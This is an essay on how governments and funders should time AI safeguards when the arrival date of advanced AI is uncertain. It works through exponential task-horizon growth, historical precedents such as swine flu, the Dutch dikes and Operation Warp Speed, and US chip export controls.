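A trigger is useful only if it fires before the harm by at least the lead time of the action it starts, meaning the time that action needs to take effect.

It is fairly easy to set a trigger early enough for sea level rise. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises about 11 centimetres in the 30 years that London needs to replace the Thames Barrier. Even if the rise speeds up a good deal, a trigger a few tens of centimetres below the danger level leaves enough time.

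AI capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap has to be much larger. Suppose a safeguard takes *L* months, the measure doubles every *d* months, and harm begins when it reaches *H*. During the lead time the measure doubles *L*/*d* times, so it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*d*. Work on the safeguard must start when the measure is no higher than

*H* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, work on a safeguard that takes 18 months has to start five doublings early, when task length is 1/32 of the danger level. In early 2025 the historical doubling time was about seven months, so work on the same safeguard could have started at about 1/6 of the danger level.

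| Time the safeguard takes | Start at this share of the danger level if AI doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 1/2 | about 1/3 |
| 18 months | about 1/6 | 1/32 |
| 36 months | about 1/35 | about 1/1,000 |

A trigger set at 1/6 of the danger level in 2025 and left unchanged now gives about nine months' warning. The safeguard would be ready nine months too late, when the measure was already more than five times the danger level.

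Suppose the danger begins when AI can do tasks that take a skilled person a working year, or 2,000 hours, which is roughly the level Kokotajlo now expects an Automated Coder to need. At the current pace, a safeguard that takes 18 months has to start when AI can do tasks of about 62 hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, so AI would reach that level a little over four months after their report, in the spring of 2027. A safeguard that takes three years should have started at about two hours, which the best models had passed by the end of 2025.

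The pace of progress can also change during the lead time. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months midway through the 18-month lead time, the measure would double 7.5 times, so work on the safeguard would have to start when the measure was at about 1/180 of the danger level.

Shortening the lead time does more good than trying to guess such changes. If planning, hiring and getting permission take 12 of the 18 months, an organisation can do that work beforehand and set its trigger for the remaining six months at 1/3 of the danger level. It can then wait a year longer before committing most of the money. Governments can similarly draft standby laws that take effect at a trigger. On the Thames, the Environment Agency is securing land for defences that it may not build for decades,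 and its *What needs to be done across the estuary* calls for a plan for raising the walls to be ready by 2030, ten years before the first deadline.

### How triggers fail

The signpost may be too noisy to be useful, as the Barrier closures were. METR's measure of task length is also uncertain, but less damagingly, because the uncertainty affects the measured level more than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the measured level wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

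If the new measurements are off by that factor of 2.3, the true level in November could have been 62 hours, which is the trigger in the example. A careful planner would allow for this and start the 18-month safeguard now. The allowance brings the start forward by only about four months, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings. A 10% error in the doubling time matters about half as much, putting the trigger anywhere between 1/23 and 1/47 of the danger level.

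Time horizons may also not grow evenly with task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult than those that take two minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, which is reassuring for a trigger at 62 hours. But it would be a mistake to set a trigger based on how quickly models progressed below half an hour.

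A bigger worry is that the signpost measures something other than the danger. METR's trend rests mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time under METR's measure with the length in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. The estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as high as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as high as Google's.

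A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. If the danger comes from AI doing messy real work, a planner using METR's measure would start the safeguard at least 18 months too early, and by Naam's account the gap is growing. Naam's data don't cover Anthropic, though, which may be well ahead of the other two. A trigger based on the internal evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report would be of little use to an outside funder or a parliament, because they couldn't tell whether it had been met.

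Some of the most important abilities have no usable scale yet. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and none was good enough. A year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar", and it now rates one of Anthropic's "borderline above the bar". A few such tasks and a handful of grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. A planner who cares about research judgement could treat the first fully usable test as a trigger, but would have little idea how much warning it gave.

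Even a clear signal may lead to nothing if nobody has to act on it. On the Colorado River, flows fell below the level that analysts had identified as dangerous, and the states still couldn't agree on long-term rules. On the Thames, the Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, and other organisations and landowners maintain the rest. In London, an act of 1879 lets the agency do neglected work itself and recover the cost from the owner, but elsewhere it has no express power to force owners to do maintenance. METR has even less power, since it can report that AI has passed a level but can't make a company or government act.

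Kolt and colleagues found that the main AI governance frameworks include ways to change the rules but don't specify what information would lead to a change. For instance, it isn't clear what the European Union would have to learn before adding a system to the high-risk list in its AI Act. They don't think this omission is necessarily a defect, because no one can write a rule for every contingency, and open-ended standards leave regulators free to respond to surprises. Such standards also allow regulators to do nothing, so a reasonable compromise would be a trigger that requires the regulator to decide by a fixed date and explain publicly why it has acted or not.

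People can also move the threshold when it gets close, sometimes for good reasons. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder because a new model had impressed him, and the Environment Agency's corrected tide levels would have changed its deadlines even if its sea-level forecast had stayed the same. AI companies set the thresholds for their own models and can rewrite them too. A change is suspicious if the only new information is that the prepared action has become expensive. Writing down the reason for a threshold helps, because anyone who wants to move it then has to show that the reason was wrong. Making changes only at scheduled reviews, as the Thames plan does, also helps, but a ten-year cycle would be too slow for AI, where the length of task that models can complete more than triples in six months.

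### What forecasts are still for

The Environment Agency expects closures to increase faster as sea level rise accelerates, which will make the trend easier to detect. By then, it may be too late to start a 30-year project. When harm will arrive before a response can be completed, planners have to act on a forecast, before the signpost is clear.

A trigger depends on the growth rate. During 2026, estimates of the doubling time fell from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and then to 3.6. For the 18-month safeguard and a danger level of 2,000 hours, those revisions would have lowered the trigger from about 210 hours to about 105, and then to 62. A planner who updated the trigger each time was still following forecasts, but each revision brought it forward by only about one doubling, or around four months, and the safeguard stayed the same.

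The planner also needs to forecast only as far ahead as the lead time, and forecasters disagree less about the next few years than about the distant future. In August, the three AI Futures forecasters nearly agreed on the earliest plausible dates for an Automated Coder, but their latest plausible dates were decades apart. Short-term forecasts can still be badly wrong, as theirs were about the speed-up that METR reported in November.

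Kolt and colleagues give a reason to err on the early side. When harm can spread quickly through connected systems, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the cost of acting early usually grows steadily. Starting the example safeguard four months too soon means paying for four extra months of upkeep, but if it starts four months too late, AI passes the danger level and doubles again before the safeguard is ready.

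The danger level is the hardest part to justify because no one has observed it. The 2,000 hours in the example came from a forecaster's guess about software engineers, and a government worried about cyberattacks might reasonably choose 200. That tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, so the government would have to start the safeguard a year earlier. With a danger level of 200 hours, an 18-month safeguard should have started when AI reached about six hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored around twelve by early March 2026.

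## What happened when governments acted, or failed to act, on a forecast?

Governments have often had to commit money before they knew whether a forecast was right. The United States spent money in 1976 because it expected a flu pandemic, and in 1980 because it expected expensive oil. The Netherlands put off raising its dikes until the flood of 1953. In 2020 the United States paid for Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

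### Synthetic fuels, 1980 to 1986

The Iranian Revolution pushed up oil prices in 1979, and President Jimmy Carter responded with a plan for an $88 billion corporation to support alternatives to imported oil. According to Time's *The Synthetic Fuels Corporation is mired in mismanagement*, the goal was the equivalent of 2.5 million barrels of oil a day by 1990. EBSCO's *Synthetic Fuels Corporation* explains that synthetic fuel, such as oil made from coal or shale, could compete only if oil prices kept rising, and that the plan was based on the assumption that they would.

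Congress created a smaller version, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, in the *Energy Security Act* (1980), with an initial $20 billion. *A Billion Here A Billion There* (1980), a law journal article, quotes the Corporation's production goals of at least 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Congress also ruled out closing the Corporation before September 1992. Both the goals and the minimum term rested on one view of the oil price.

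Resources for the Future's *Whither Synfuels* lists, in order of priority, the kinds of help the Corporation could offer, starting with price guarantees. Under a price guarantee, the government pays the difference if the market price falls below an agreed level. This costs the government most when the forecast of high oil prices is wrong, but nothing if the plant never opens.

Most of the plants never opened. At the start of 1983 only two major ones were under construction, and both had been started before the Corporation existed. Resources for the Future's *Synfuels* (1983) gives their combined capacity as 32,000 barrels a day, about 6% of the 1987 goal. In February 1983 the Congressional Research Service (1983) thought that even 30,000 to 60,000 barrels a day by 1987 would be a major achievement. The targets were therefore out of reach well before the price of oil collapsed, when it was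 still about twice what it had been before the revolution.

The Corporation's own awards did even less. *Synthetic Fuels Corporation's progress in aiding synthetic fuels development* reports two contracts, for plants with a combined output of 9,500 barrels a day. The Corporation planned to award up to $14.8 billion to about twelve projects that would produce 132,000 barrels a day. At that rate, about $112,000 per daily barrel, reaching 500,000 barrels a day would have taken about $56 billion, nearly three times the Corporation's initial funding.

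Then oil prices crashed, to a low of about $7 a barrel according to EBSCO. Congress took back $7.2 billion in 1984 and voted the next year to close the Corporation. It closed in April 1986, more than six years before the earliest closing date in the original law. The commitment was easier to reverse than it looked because one Congress can't bind the next, but the contracts were harder to undo. The termination law, reprinted in the U.S. Code, transferred the Corporation's duties to the Treasury and let the Treasury renegotiate an existing shale-oil contract only if the company agreed.

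The Corporation never spent most of its money, so the direct loss was much smaller than $20 billion, but it had little to show after six years. Resources for the Future's *The Death of Synfuels* partly blames the decision to require a certain output by a certain date instead of paying for research and development. A few pilot plants would have taught engineers what synthetic fuel really cost, which would have been useful if oil had become scarce later. If oil had stayed expensive, pilot plants alone wouldn't have replaced many imports. But the Corporation was a poor hedge even in that case, which it was meant for, because it was never going to make enough fuel to matter by 1987.

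### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976, laboratories found swine flu in four soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey. One of them had died. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it. Scientists believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and that almost nobody under 50 had any immunity. Searches outside the camp, including abroad, found no human-to-human spread.

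*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reviewed the US response to the 1976 swine flu outbreak for health secretary Joseph Califano. The government's outside experts on vaccination met on 10 March 1976. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but none gave a number in the meeting. They agreed only that a pandemic was possible, that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

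Officials stated the forecast with more certainty each time they passed it on. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote in a memorandum three days later that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. Mathews had asked his officials about the probability, and they had answered that it was unknown. He took that to mean it was above zero, and thought no politician could later defend having done nothing.

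President Gerald Ford announced on 24 March that the government would seek $135 million for enough vaccine for every man, woman and child. Sencer had given a two-week deadline because the manufacturers needed to order the eggs in which they grow flu vaccine. The deadline applied only to making the vaccine, since injections could not start for months, but Sencer's memorandum combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to inject people.

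At the March meeting one expert, Russell Alexander, had asked at what point they would stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travel could spread the flu across the country faster than clinics could respond. This was a serious objection, but Neustadt and Fineberg report that sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and finished vaccinating within two months of a new outbreak. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking the military how to do it in two to four weeks, but nobody followed up.

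Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection in eleven weeks, twice the previous record for a flu season. Doctors found only one more case of swine flu that they couldn't trace directly to pigs. In late November, doctors in Minnesota began reporting vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. On 16 December the government suspended the programme.

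The risk of the syndrome was about eleven times higher with the vaccine than without it, but still only about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying of it was about 1 in 2 million. Among 40 million people, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The suspension also left elderly and chronically ill people without protection against Victoria flu, the strain actually in circulation, because manufacturers had combined that vaccine with the swine flu one. Califano released the combined vaccine in February 1977. Restarting cost only $15,000 to $30,000, for new consent forms, but nobody could reverse the injuries. Sencer lost his job, and people in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco.

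Going ahead made sense in March, and would have even if the side effect had been known. Suppose a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans, or about 1 in 4,300. A vaccine that always worked and killed 1 in 2 million recipients would then save more lives than it took if the chance of a pandemic was above about 1 in 460. The experts' odds in March were at least nine times that, so making the vaccine was clearly a good idea. By October the Southern Hemisphere's flu season had passed without an outbreak, and the odds must have been much lower. But no official had stated the odds in March, so nobody was obliged to notice that they had fallen.

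The government's auditors recommended scheduling formal re-evaluations of such a programme in advance. Sencer replied that officials had reconsidered it three times, in June, July and December. In their closing chapter, *Reflections* (National Academies Press), Neustadt and Fineberg argue that dates alone would not have helped. Officials also needed to write down their assumptions, such as one dose per person and no need for new liability laws, along with what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead. Neustadt and Fineberg would have let manufacturers start production but made mass vaccination depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. With a two-month lead time, that might still have been too slow for a fast pandemic, so vaccinating high-risk people first would have been a sensible precaution.

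### The Dutch dikes before 1953

Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, behind dikes. Until the late 1930s, engineers generally based the height of the dikes on the worst flood so far. In 1939 Pieter Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the national water agency, published a method for estimating how often the sea would reach a given height, including heights nobody had yet seen. A colleague, Johan van Veen, concluded that many dikes in the south of the country urgently needed strengthening.

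An official committee that began work the same year agreed with them. It recommended planning for a water level of just over 4 metres above the Dutch reference level by the year 2000 at the Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam. The record was 3.28 metres, set in 1894. In 1953 the water reached 3.85 metres. The Delta Committee (1962), which the government appointed after the flood, reprints these figures. By these figures, the earlier committee's forecast was good enough to act on. Unlike the swine flu forecast, though, the committee's forecast gave no reason to expect a disaster in any particular year.

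Before the flood, the government committed a little money to flood protection. It dammed one river branch in 1950, which protected the islands beside it, and built some new dikes to the higher standard. The Delta Committee says the country had not considered the larger measures because they cost so much. War and occupation explain the first few years of delay, and rebuilding the country took priority afterwards. The Watersnoodmuseum, the Dutch flood museum, adds that municipalities looked after their own dikes and cooperated little. In November 1952 the minister asked for a study of closing the largest sea inlets, and on 29 January 1953 van Veen submitted another report calling for better dikes, according to EBSCO.

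The storm came three nights later. The water overtopped the dikes and wore away their inner slopes, and 1,835 people drowned. More than 72,000 had to leave their homes. The government and a disaster fund spent about 1.1 billion guilders, and the total damage was considerably higher. Wemelsfelder, in *The Disaster in the Netherlands Caused by the Storm Flood*, written later that year, says that work to strengthen the dikes had already started but the flood came before the country was ready.

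The flood could have been much worse. When a dike on the Hollandse IJssel river started to fail, somebody steered a ship into the gap. More than a million people lived behind the dike, in the lowest part of the Netherlands, according to Canon van Nederland's *The great flood*.

Dutch politicians who put off work on the dikes after the war were unlikely to face a flood as high as the one in 1953. The Delta Committee estimated that the sea would reach that level about once in 300 years, which makes the chance of it happening between 1946 and 1953 about 2.3%. Averaged over 300 years, such a flood would cost about 4 million guilders and kill six people a year. The works the committee went on to recommend would cost 1.5 to 2 billion guilders, and the annual interest alone on that sum would be many times 4 million.

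The delay looks reasonable on that calculation, which leaves out floods worse than the one in 1953. The mathematicians who advised the Delta Committee also counted the capital invested in the country's economic centre, which had escaped in 1953 largely by luck. They concluded that the centre's defences should withstand a storm expected once in 125,000 years. Some protection was also quick to build. The committee proposed a barrier on the Hollandse IJssel in May 1953, and it could have been used by the winter of 1957. If the government had started building it in 1946, it would probably have been ready before the 1953 flood.

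After the flood, the Netherlands spent the money and built the Delta Works, a system of dams and dikes, between 1954 and 1997. The committee scheduled the easier closures first so that engineers could learn from them before attempting the biggest inlets. Kruizinga and Lewis (2018), in *How High is High Enough?*, found that the committee settled on a standard of 5 metres partly because the country wouldn't pay for much more. Members consoled themselves that later governments could raise the dikes.

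The committee also left its doubts out of its advice. Its members disagreed about how to estimate future floods, but they feared that the public would soon forget 1953 and that an uncertain report would lead to endless debate. Sencer and his colleagues hid their doubts too, and lost their credibility as a result. The Delta Committee kept its credibility, I think largely because a winter without a flood could not prove it wrong and building a dike too high rarely hurts anyone.

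### Operation Warp Speed, 2020 to 2021

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed to develop Covid-19 vaccines. The pandemic had already arrived, so the government had to forecast whether a vaccine would work and how soon it would be ready. Vaccines usually took years to develop, and the fastest until then, for mumps, had taken about four. The government still set a target of 300 million doses by January 2021.

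Officials supported six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, rather than trying to pick the winner. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines used messenger RNA, AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's used a harmless virus to carry genetic instructions, and Novavax's and Sanofi's used a protein from the coronavirus. The budget grew from about $10 billion to about $18 billion by October 2020. For most candidates, the government paid for trials and for factories to start making doses before the trials finished. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine.

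As a rough estimate, suppose each of the six candidates had a 30% chance of success. If they succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. If the two candidates in each technology always succeeded or failed together, it would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The truth was presumably in between, and both figures are more than double the 30% from backing one.

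US regulators authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. They never authorised AstraZeneca's or the original Sanofi vaccine. A factory in Baltimore ruined about 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses. Manufacturers had released only about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of the programme's target. But they had doses ready within weeks of the trial results. Waiting for those results before starting to manufacture would have added months.

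The government could lose its money on a vaccine that failed, but it did not have to give that vaccine to anyone. In June 2020 the regulator announced that it would expect a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases in a large trial. The announcement answered Alexander's question from 1976 before the injections started. The vaccines still had side effects too rare to find in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, including blood clots after Johnson & Johnson's, so vaccines still need monitoring after a trial.

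The US could have afforded to lose the whole $18 billion vaccine budget. Its economy produced about $21 trillion a year, so a vaccine that made it 1% larger for one month would have roughly repaid that budget. Covid-19 was also killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021.

### How the cases compare

| Case | What officials could undo | Review points | Loss from acting if the forecast was wrong | Loss from not acting if it was right |
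|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fuels | Money not yet spent | None; a fixed output and a minimum life | Part of $20 billion | More years of costly imported oil |
| Swine flu | Unused doses, but not injuries | None agreed in advance | $135 million, about 380 cases of paralysis, lost trust | Tens of thousands of deaths or more |
| Dutch dikes | Little; a dam is permanent, though engineers can raise it | None that forced a decision | 1.5 to 2 billion guilders | 1,835 deaths in 1953, and possibly far more |
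| Warp Speed | Orders and unused doses | Trial results before use | About $18 billion | Months more of the pandemic |

In three of the four cases, failing to act would have been much worse than acting needlessly, which favours acting even when the odds are fairly low. But that doesn't mean officials should have taken every step at once. For swine flu, most of the benefit of acting early came from making the vaccine, which was about $100 million of the estimated cost, while nearly all the harm came from injecting it. Warp Speed kept manufacturing separate from injection. Congress could have taken a similar approach in 1980 by paying for pilot plants and making larger ones depend on the price of oil staying above a certain level for a few years.

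Synthetic fuels were different because being late would have done less harm. Expensive oil hurts, but the harm builds up over years and people adapt by using less. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation would have been wasteful at almost any reasonable probability of expensive oil, because its targets required far more money than it had.

Without review points, officials kept vaccinating against a disease that had disappeared, and the Dutch kept postponing work that engineers had said was necessary. An observable trigger for review would have been harder to design for the Dutch, because everyone expected quiet winters whether or not the dikes were high enough. They needed a deadline for a decision, such as a date by which the minister had to accept or reject the committee's flood levels.

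Hiding doubt has also had mixed results. Ford's unqualified promise made his program hard to stop, but the Delta Committee's unqualified advice got the dams built. Hiding doubt is most dangerous when the plan may need to change.

### What four cases can't show

These cases show how decisions can go right or wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how often governments do well by acting on forecasts, because the cases are famous for their dramatic outcomes. Historians rarely write about an engineer whose warning was ignored without harm, although by the Delta Committee's figures, van Veen's warnings could probably have been ignored without harm for decades. Warp Speed was also lucky that the coronavirus turned out to be a fairly easy target. Scientists have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s without success, and a programme that had backed six candidates in 1990 would probably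 have lost its whole investment.

AI differs from these cases in at least two important ways. One is that rivals respond to what a government does, whereas the sea did not react to Dutch dams, nor the flu virus to Ford's decision. A government that starts a crash programme because it expects transformative AI in 2027 may lead other countries to speed up, which could make the forecast come true. A government that slows its own companies has to consider who will overtake them. Oil is the closest of the four cases, because producers can cut prices to drive out a competitor. But the worst outcome in that case was wasted money, while a race could make AI itself more dangerous.

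The other difference is that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI to learn from. The Delta Committee had a century of water levels, but only seven floods in that time had gone above 2.91 metres, and its mathematicians still couldn't agree on how to extend the curve to higher levels. Flu experts had three well-documented pandemics. A vaccine can also be tested on 30,000 volunteers before millions have it, but there is no comparable way to test a country's preparations for an AI that can outthink its officials.

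## How should governments plan when the date is unknown?

Governments change course more slowly than funders do. A regulator needs a law, a budget and staff before it can act, and elections keep changing who is in charge. As Ord calculated in the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast gave a 28% chance of AI arriving in the current US presidential term. On that forecast, there was a 72% chance that the president who made today's AI policy would be out of office when AI arrived. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier, which raises the 28%.

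A new president can drop a predecessor's regulation within months, but repealing a law takes another act of Congress. In January 2025, days before Donald Trump took office, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, tightened export controls on AI chips and added one on the weights of some advanced models. On 13 May, two days before the rule was to take effect, the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

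Suppose officials can issue a rule today that has a 50% chance of surviving each change of president. They could instead seek a law that would take the rest of this term to pass and set up, but would have an 80% chance of surviving each change. Ord puts the chance that AI arrives this term at 28%, next term at 35%, in the third term at 13% and later at 24%. If everything after the third term counts as a single fourth term, the rule would be in force when AI arrives about 52% of the time and the law about 49%. Doing both would raise the chance to at least about 77%.

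### Chip controls depend on the date

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the specialised tools for making them. The controls help most if AI comes early and may backfire if it comes late, because they leave Chinese chipmakers a captive market.

Suppose that without controls China would always have half as much computing power for AI as the United States. With them, it starts at 20% of the US level in late 2022, but the ratio then grows by a tenth each year as Chinese chipmakers improve. By late 2028 China would have 35%, so the controls would still be helping. By late 2035 it would have 69%, more than if the United States had never acted. The break-even date depends heavily on the growth rate, which nobody knows:

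| Yearly growth in China's ratio under the controls | Controls stop helping in |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2041 |
| 10% | 2032 |
| 20% | 2027 |

At 10%, Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast puts somewhat more than half of the probability before the break-even date, while Ord's median of 2038 is well after it. So they could disagree about the controls even if they agreed about China.

Only the growth in China's chip industry that the export controls cause should count against them, and China might have built that industry anyway. The United States had already cut off Huawei, China's leading chip designer, from American suppliers in 2019. The ban on chipmaking tools also slows the Chinese industry that the ban on chips encourages. A government that was sure AI would come late might keep the ban on tools and drop the ban on chips, so that China went on buying American chips.

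WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, based on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts, partly supports Ord's claim that the White House weighed the risk of backfiring but was focused on shorter timelines. Some officials explicitly had AGI in mind, but others worried more about cyberattacks, biological weapons or hypersonic missiles. Experts thought China might eventually develop its own chip industry, and former White House officials said they had worked hard to understand the possible blowback. WIRED's examples are mostly of retaliation, such as action against Apple or cuts to mineral supplies. The long-term risk was therefore known, but it isn't clear that anyone compared the policy's value at different arrival dates.

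### Four years of controls

By 2026 China's AI chip industry was growing. Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward to early 2027 (Thompson, 2026, *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*), though it still trails Nvidia's best chips (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). Huawei's Eric Xu says the company's chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, 2026, *Глава Huawei*). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expects two Chinese companies to dominate the country's AI server market, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that Chinese chips as a whole will supply 90% of the domestic market.

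These figures are weaker evidence of backfiring than they look. Chinese companies can easily take 90% of a market that US rules have largely closed to their main rival, and market share doesn't measure how many chips China makes or how good they are. The figures do show that Chinese chipmakers now have the customers that the critics worried about. We would expect this in 2026 if the controls were helping now but were going to backfire by 2035.

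US policy has gone back and forth. The Biden administration tightened export controls in 2023 and 2024, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a think-tank guide to the rules of those years, criticizes the "continuous churn". In 2025 the Trump administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and then, after reported lobbying by Nvidia, offered to license sales in exchange for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that the government would refuse sales of the H200 and similar chips to China with case-by-case review, provided that China received no more than half as many of each chip as US customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the bureau's head then pressed staff to approve sales faster.

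The Commerce Department tightened the policy again in November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a rule that limits chip sales to overseas data centres and requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule came eleven days after METR's report on Anthropic, but *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) links it to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and to fears that China could rent American chips through data centres in Southeast Asia.

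The chip export controls have changed direction several times, apparently without anyone citing a new AI timeline. This could combine the drawbacks of restricting sales and allowing them. China gets some advanced chips in the years when AI might be close, but Chinese buyers who have seen the supply stop and start have good reason to stay with Huawei.

Critics and defenders of chip export controls may also have different dates in mind. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) that shutting American companies out of the whole Chinese market will harm US security as well as the economy. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that advanced AI would confer advantages America should never surrender. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2027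 could accept ITIF's argument about the long run and still want the controls.

### The advice governments are getting

The fullest official-style advice comes from Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that AI models mostly drafted under human direction. It recommends putting money first into things that pay off whenever AI comes, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. It then suggests a different timing for each kind of policy:

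- Security policy should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, without waiting for a company to sell it, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
- Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue steadily whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is costly.
- Help for workers can follow visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to build the systems for delivering it years earlier.

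This is useful because the second decision then barely depends on the forecast, and much of the third doesn't depend on it either. But Sarma and colleagues also call the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That may be true for someone deciding whether to prepare at all, but for a government that needs three years to set up a regulator, the difference determines whether the regulator exists when AGI arrives.

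They are also wary of tripwires that trigger an automatic response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. They would rather use such thresholds to prompt officials to reassess. One example is AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If that means 80 hours of skilled work, and progress continues at the pace METR reported in November, the best public models would succeed at tasks of that length half the time on METR's tests by around May 2027.

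Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, prefers automatic responses, such as tighter access or suspension of a system, with reviews every three or six months. Xavier hasn't tested the framework, but the history that Sarma and colleagues describe seems to support it. If officials did little when earlier milestones passed, they will probably do little at a threshold that only requires them to reconsider. Governments could reasonably automate cheap, reversible steps, such as an extra safety review, and let a named official decide on the expensive ones.

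The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research at the US Capitol in September 2025. They disagreed about timelines but broadly agreed on "no-regrets" actions, meaning steps worth taking whatever the forecast. The federation drew six options from the discussion: clearer definitions of dangerous capabilities, government testing and safety standards, war games and contingency plans, channels for companies to report incidents without fear of punishment, a coordination centre modelled on the one for counterterrorism, and closer work with allies.

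Brian Jackson of RAND makes a different argument for preparing in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). He expects accidents and misuse to become a normal part of life with AI, and argues that a country should care about the benefits left after the losses these cause. Suppose one country gets advanced AI first and gains 10 units a year from it, but loses 40% of that to disruption, leaving 6. A second country gets it three years later and loses only 10%, leaving 9. The second country's total gains catch up nine years after the first country started. A country that can cope with AI accidents therefore has some protection if another country gets advanced AI first.

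The insurance fails if the first country's AI improves so fast that it can shut the others out during those three years. Jackson deliberately focuses on futures between abundance and extinction, where resilience is a good investment. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely will value resilience less.

### The case for urgent national action

People who want governments to act urgently don't have to believe that AI is coming soon. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that national security leaders rarely choose their own agenda. The attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned a president's plans. Policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events, but they mostly hadn't planned for the hardest cases that might follow. Chorev and Predd argue that AI could cause such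 a crisis this decade, perhaps during this presidential term, so policymakers should prepare for the hard cases now. They add that some measures that look infeasible today will look obvious afterwards.

Others stress that a lead in AI could compound. Some officials behind the chip controls thought that a powerful AI might help build better ones, leaving rivals a generation of technology behind. In that case, a government that waited for proof would have lost by the time it acted. Sarma and colleagues add that preparing for the harder scenario often produces tools that also work in the easier ones.

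That is a strong case for planning, which takes few resources, but a weaker one for large commitments that a government can't take back. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that the possibility of catastrophe can justify almost any level of spending, while the harms of overreacting, such as rules that only the biggest companies can afford to follow, are spread out and easy to miss. The claim that preparing for the hard case also helps in the easy one is true of a team that can test AI models but not of chip controls, which may leave the United States worse off if AI comes late.

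The boldest proposal is a government crash programme to build AGI, which a congressional commission has recommended as a new Manhattan Project. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought a state-led project would be infeasible and might backfire. The original project depended on secrecy and central control, whereas private companies in many countries are now developing AI, much of it in the open.

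### Sorting the measures

The table sorts some common proposals by how much their value depends on the date.

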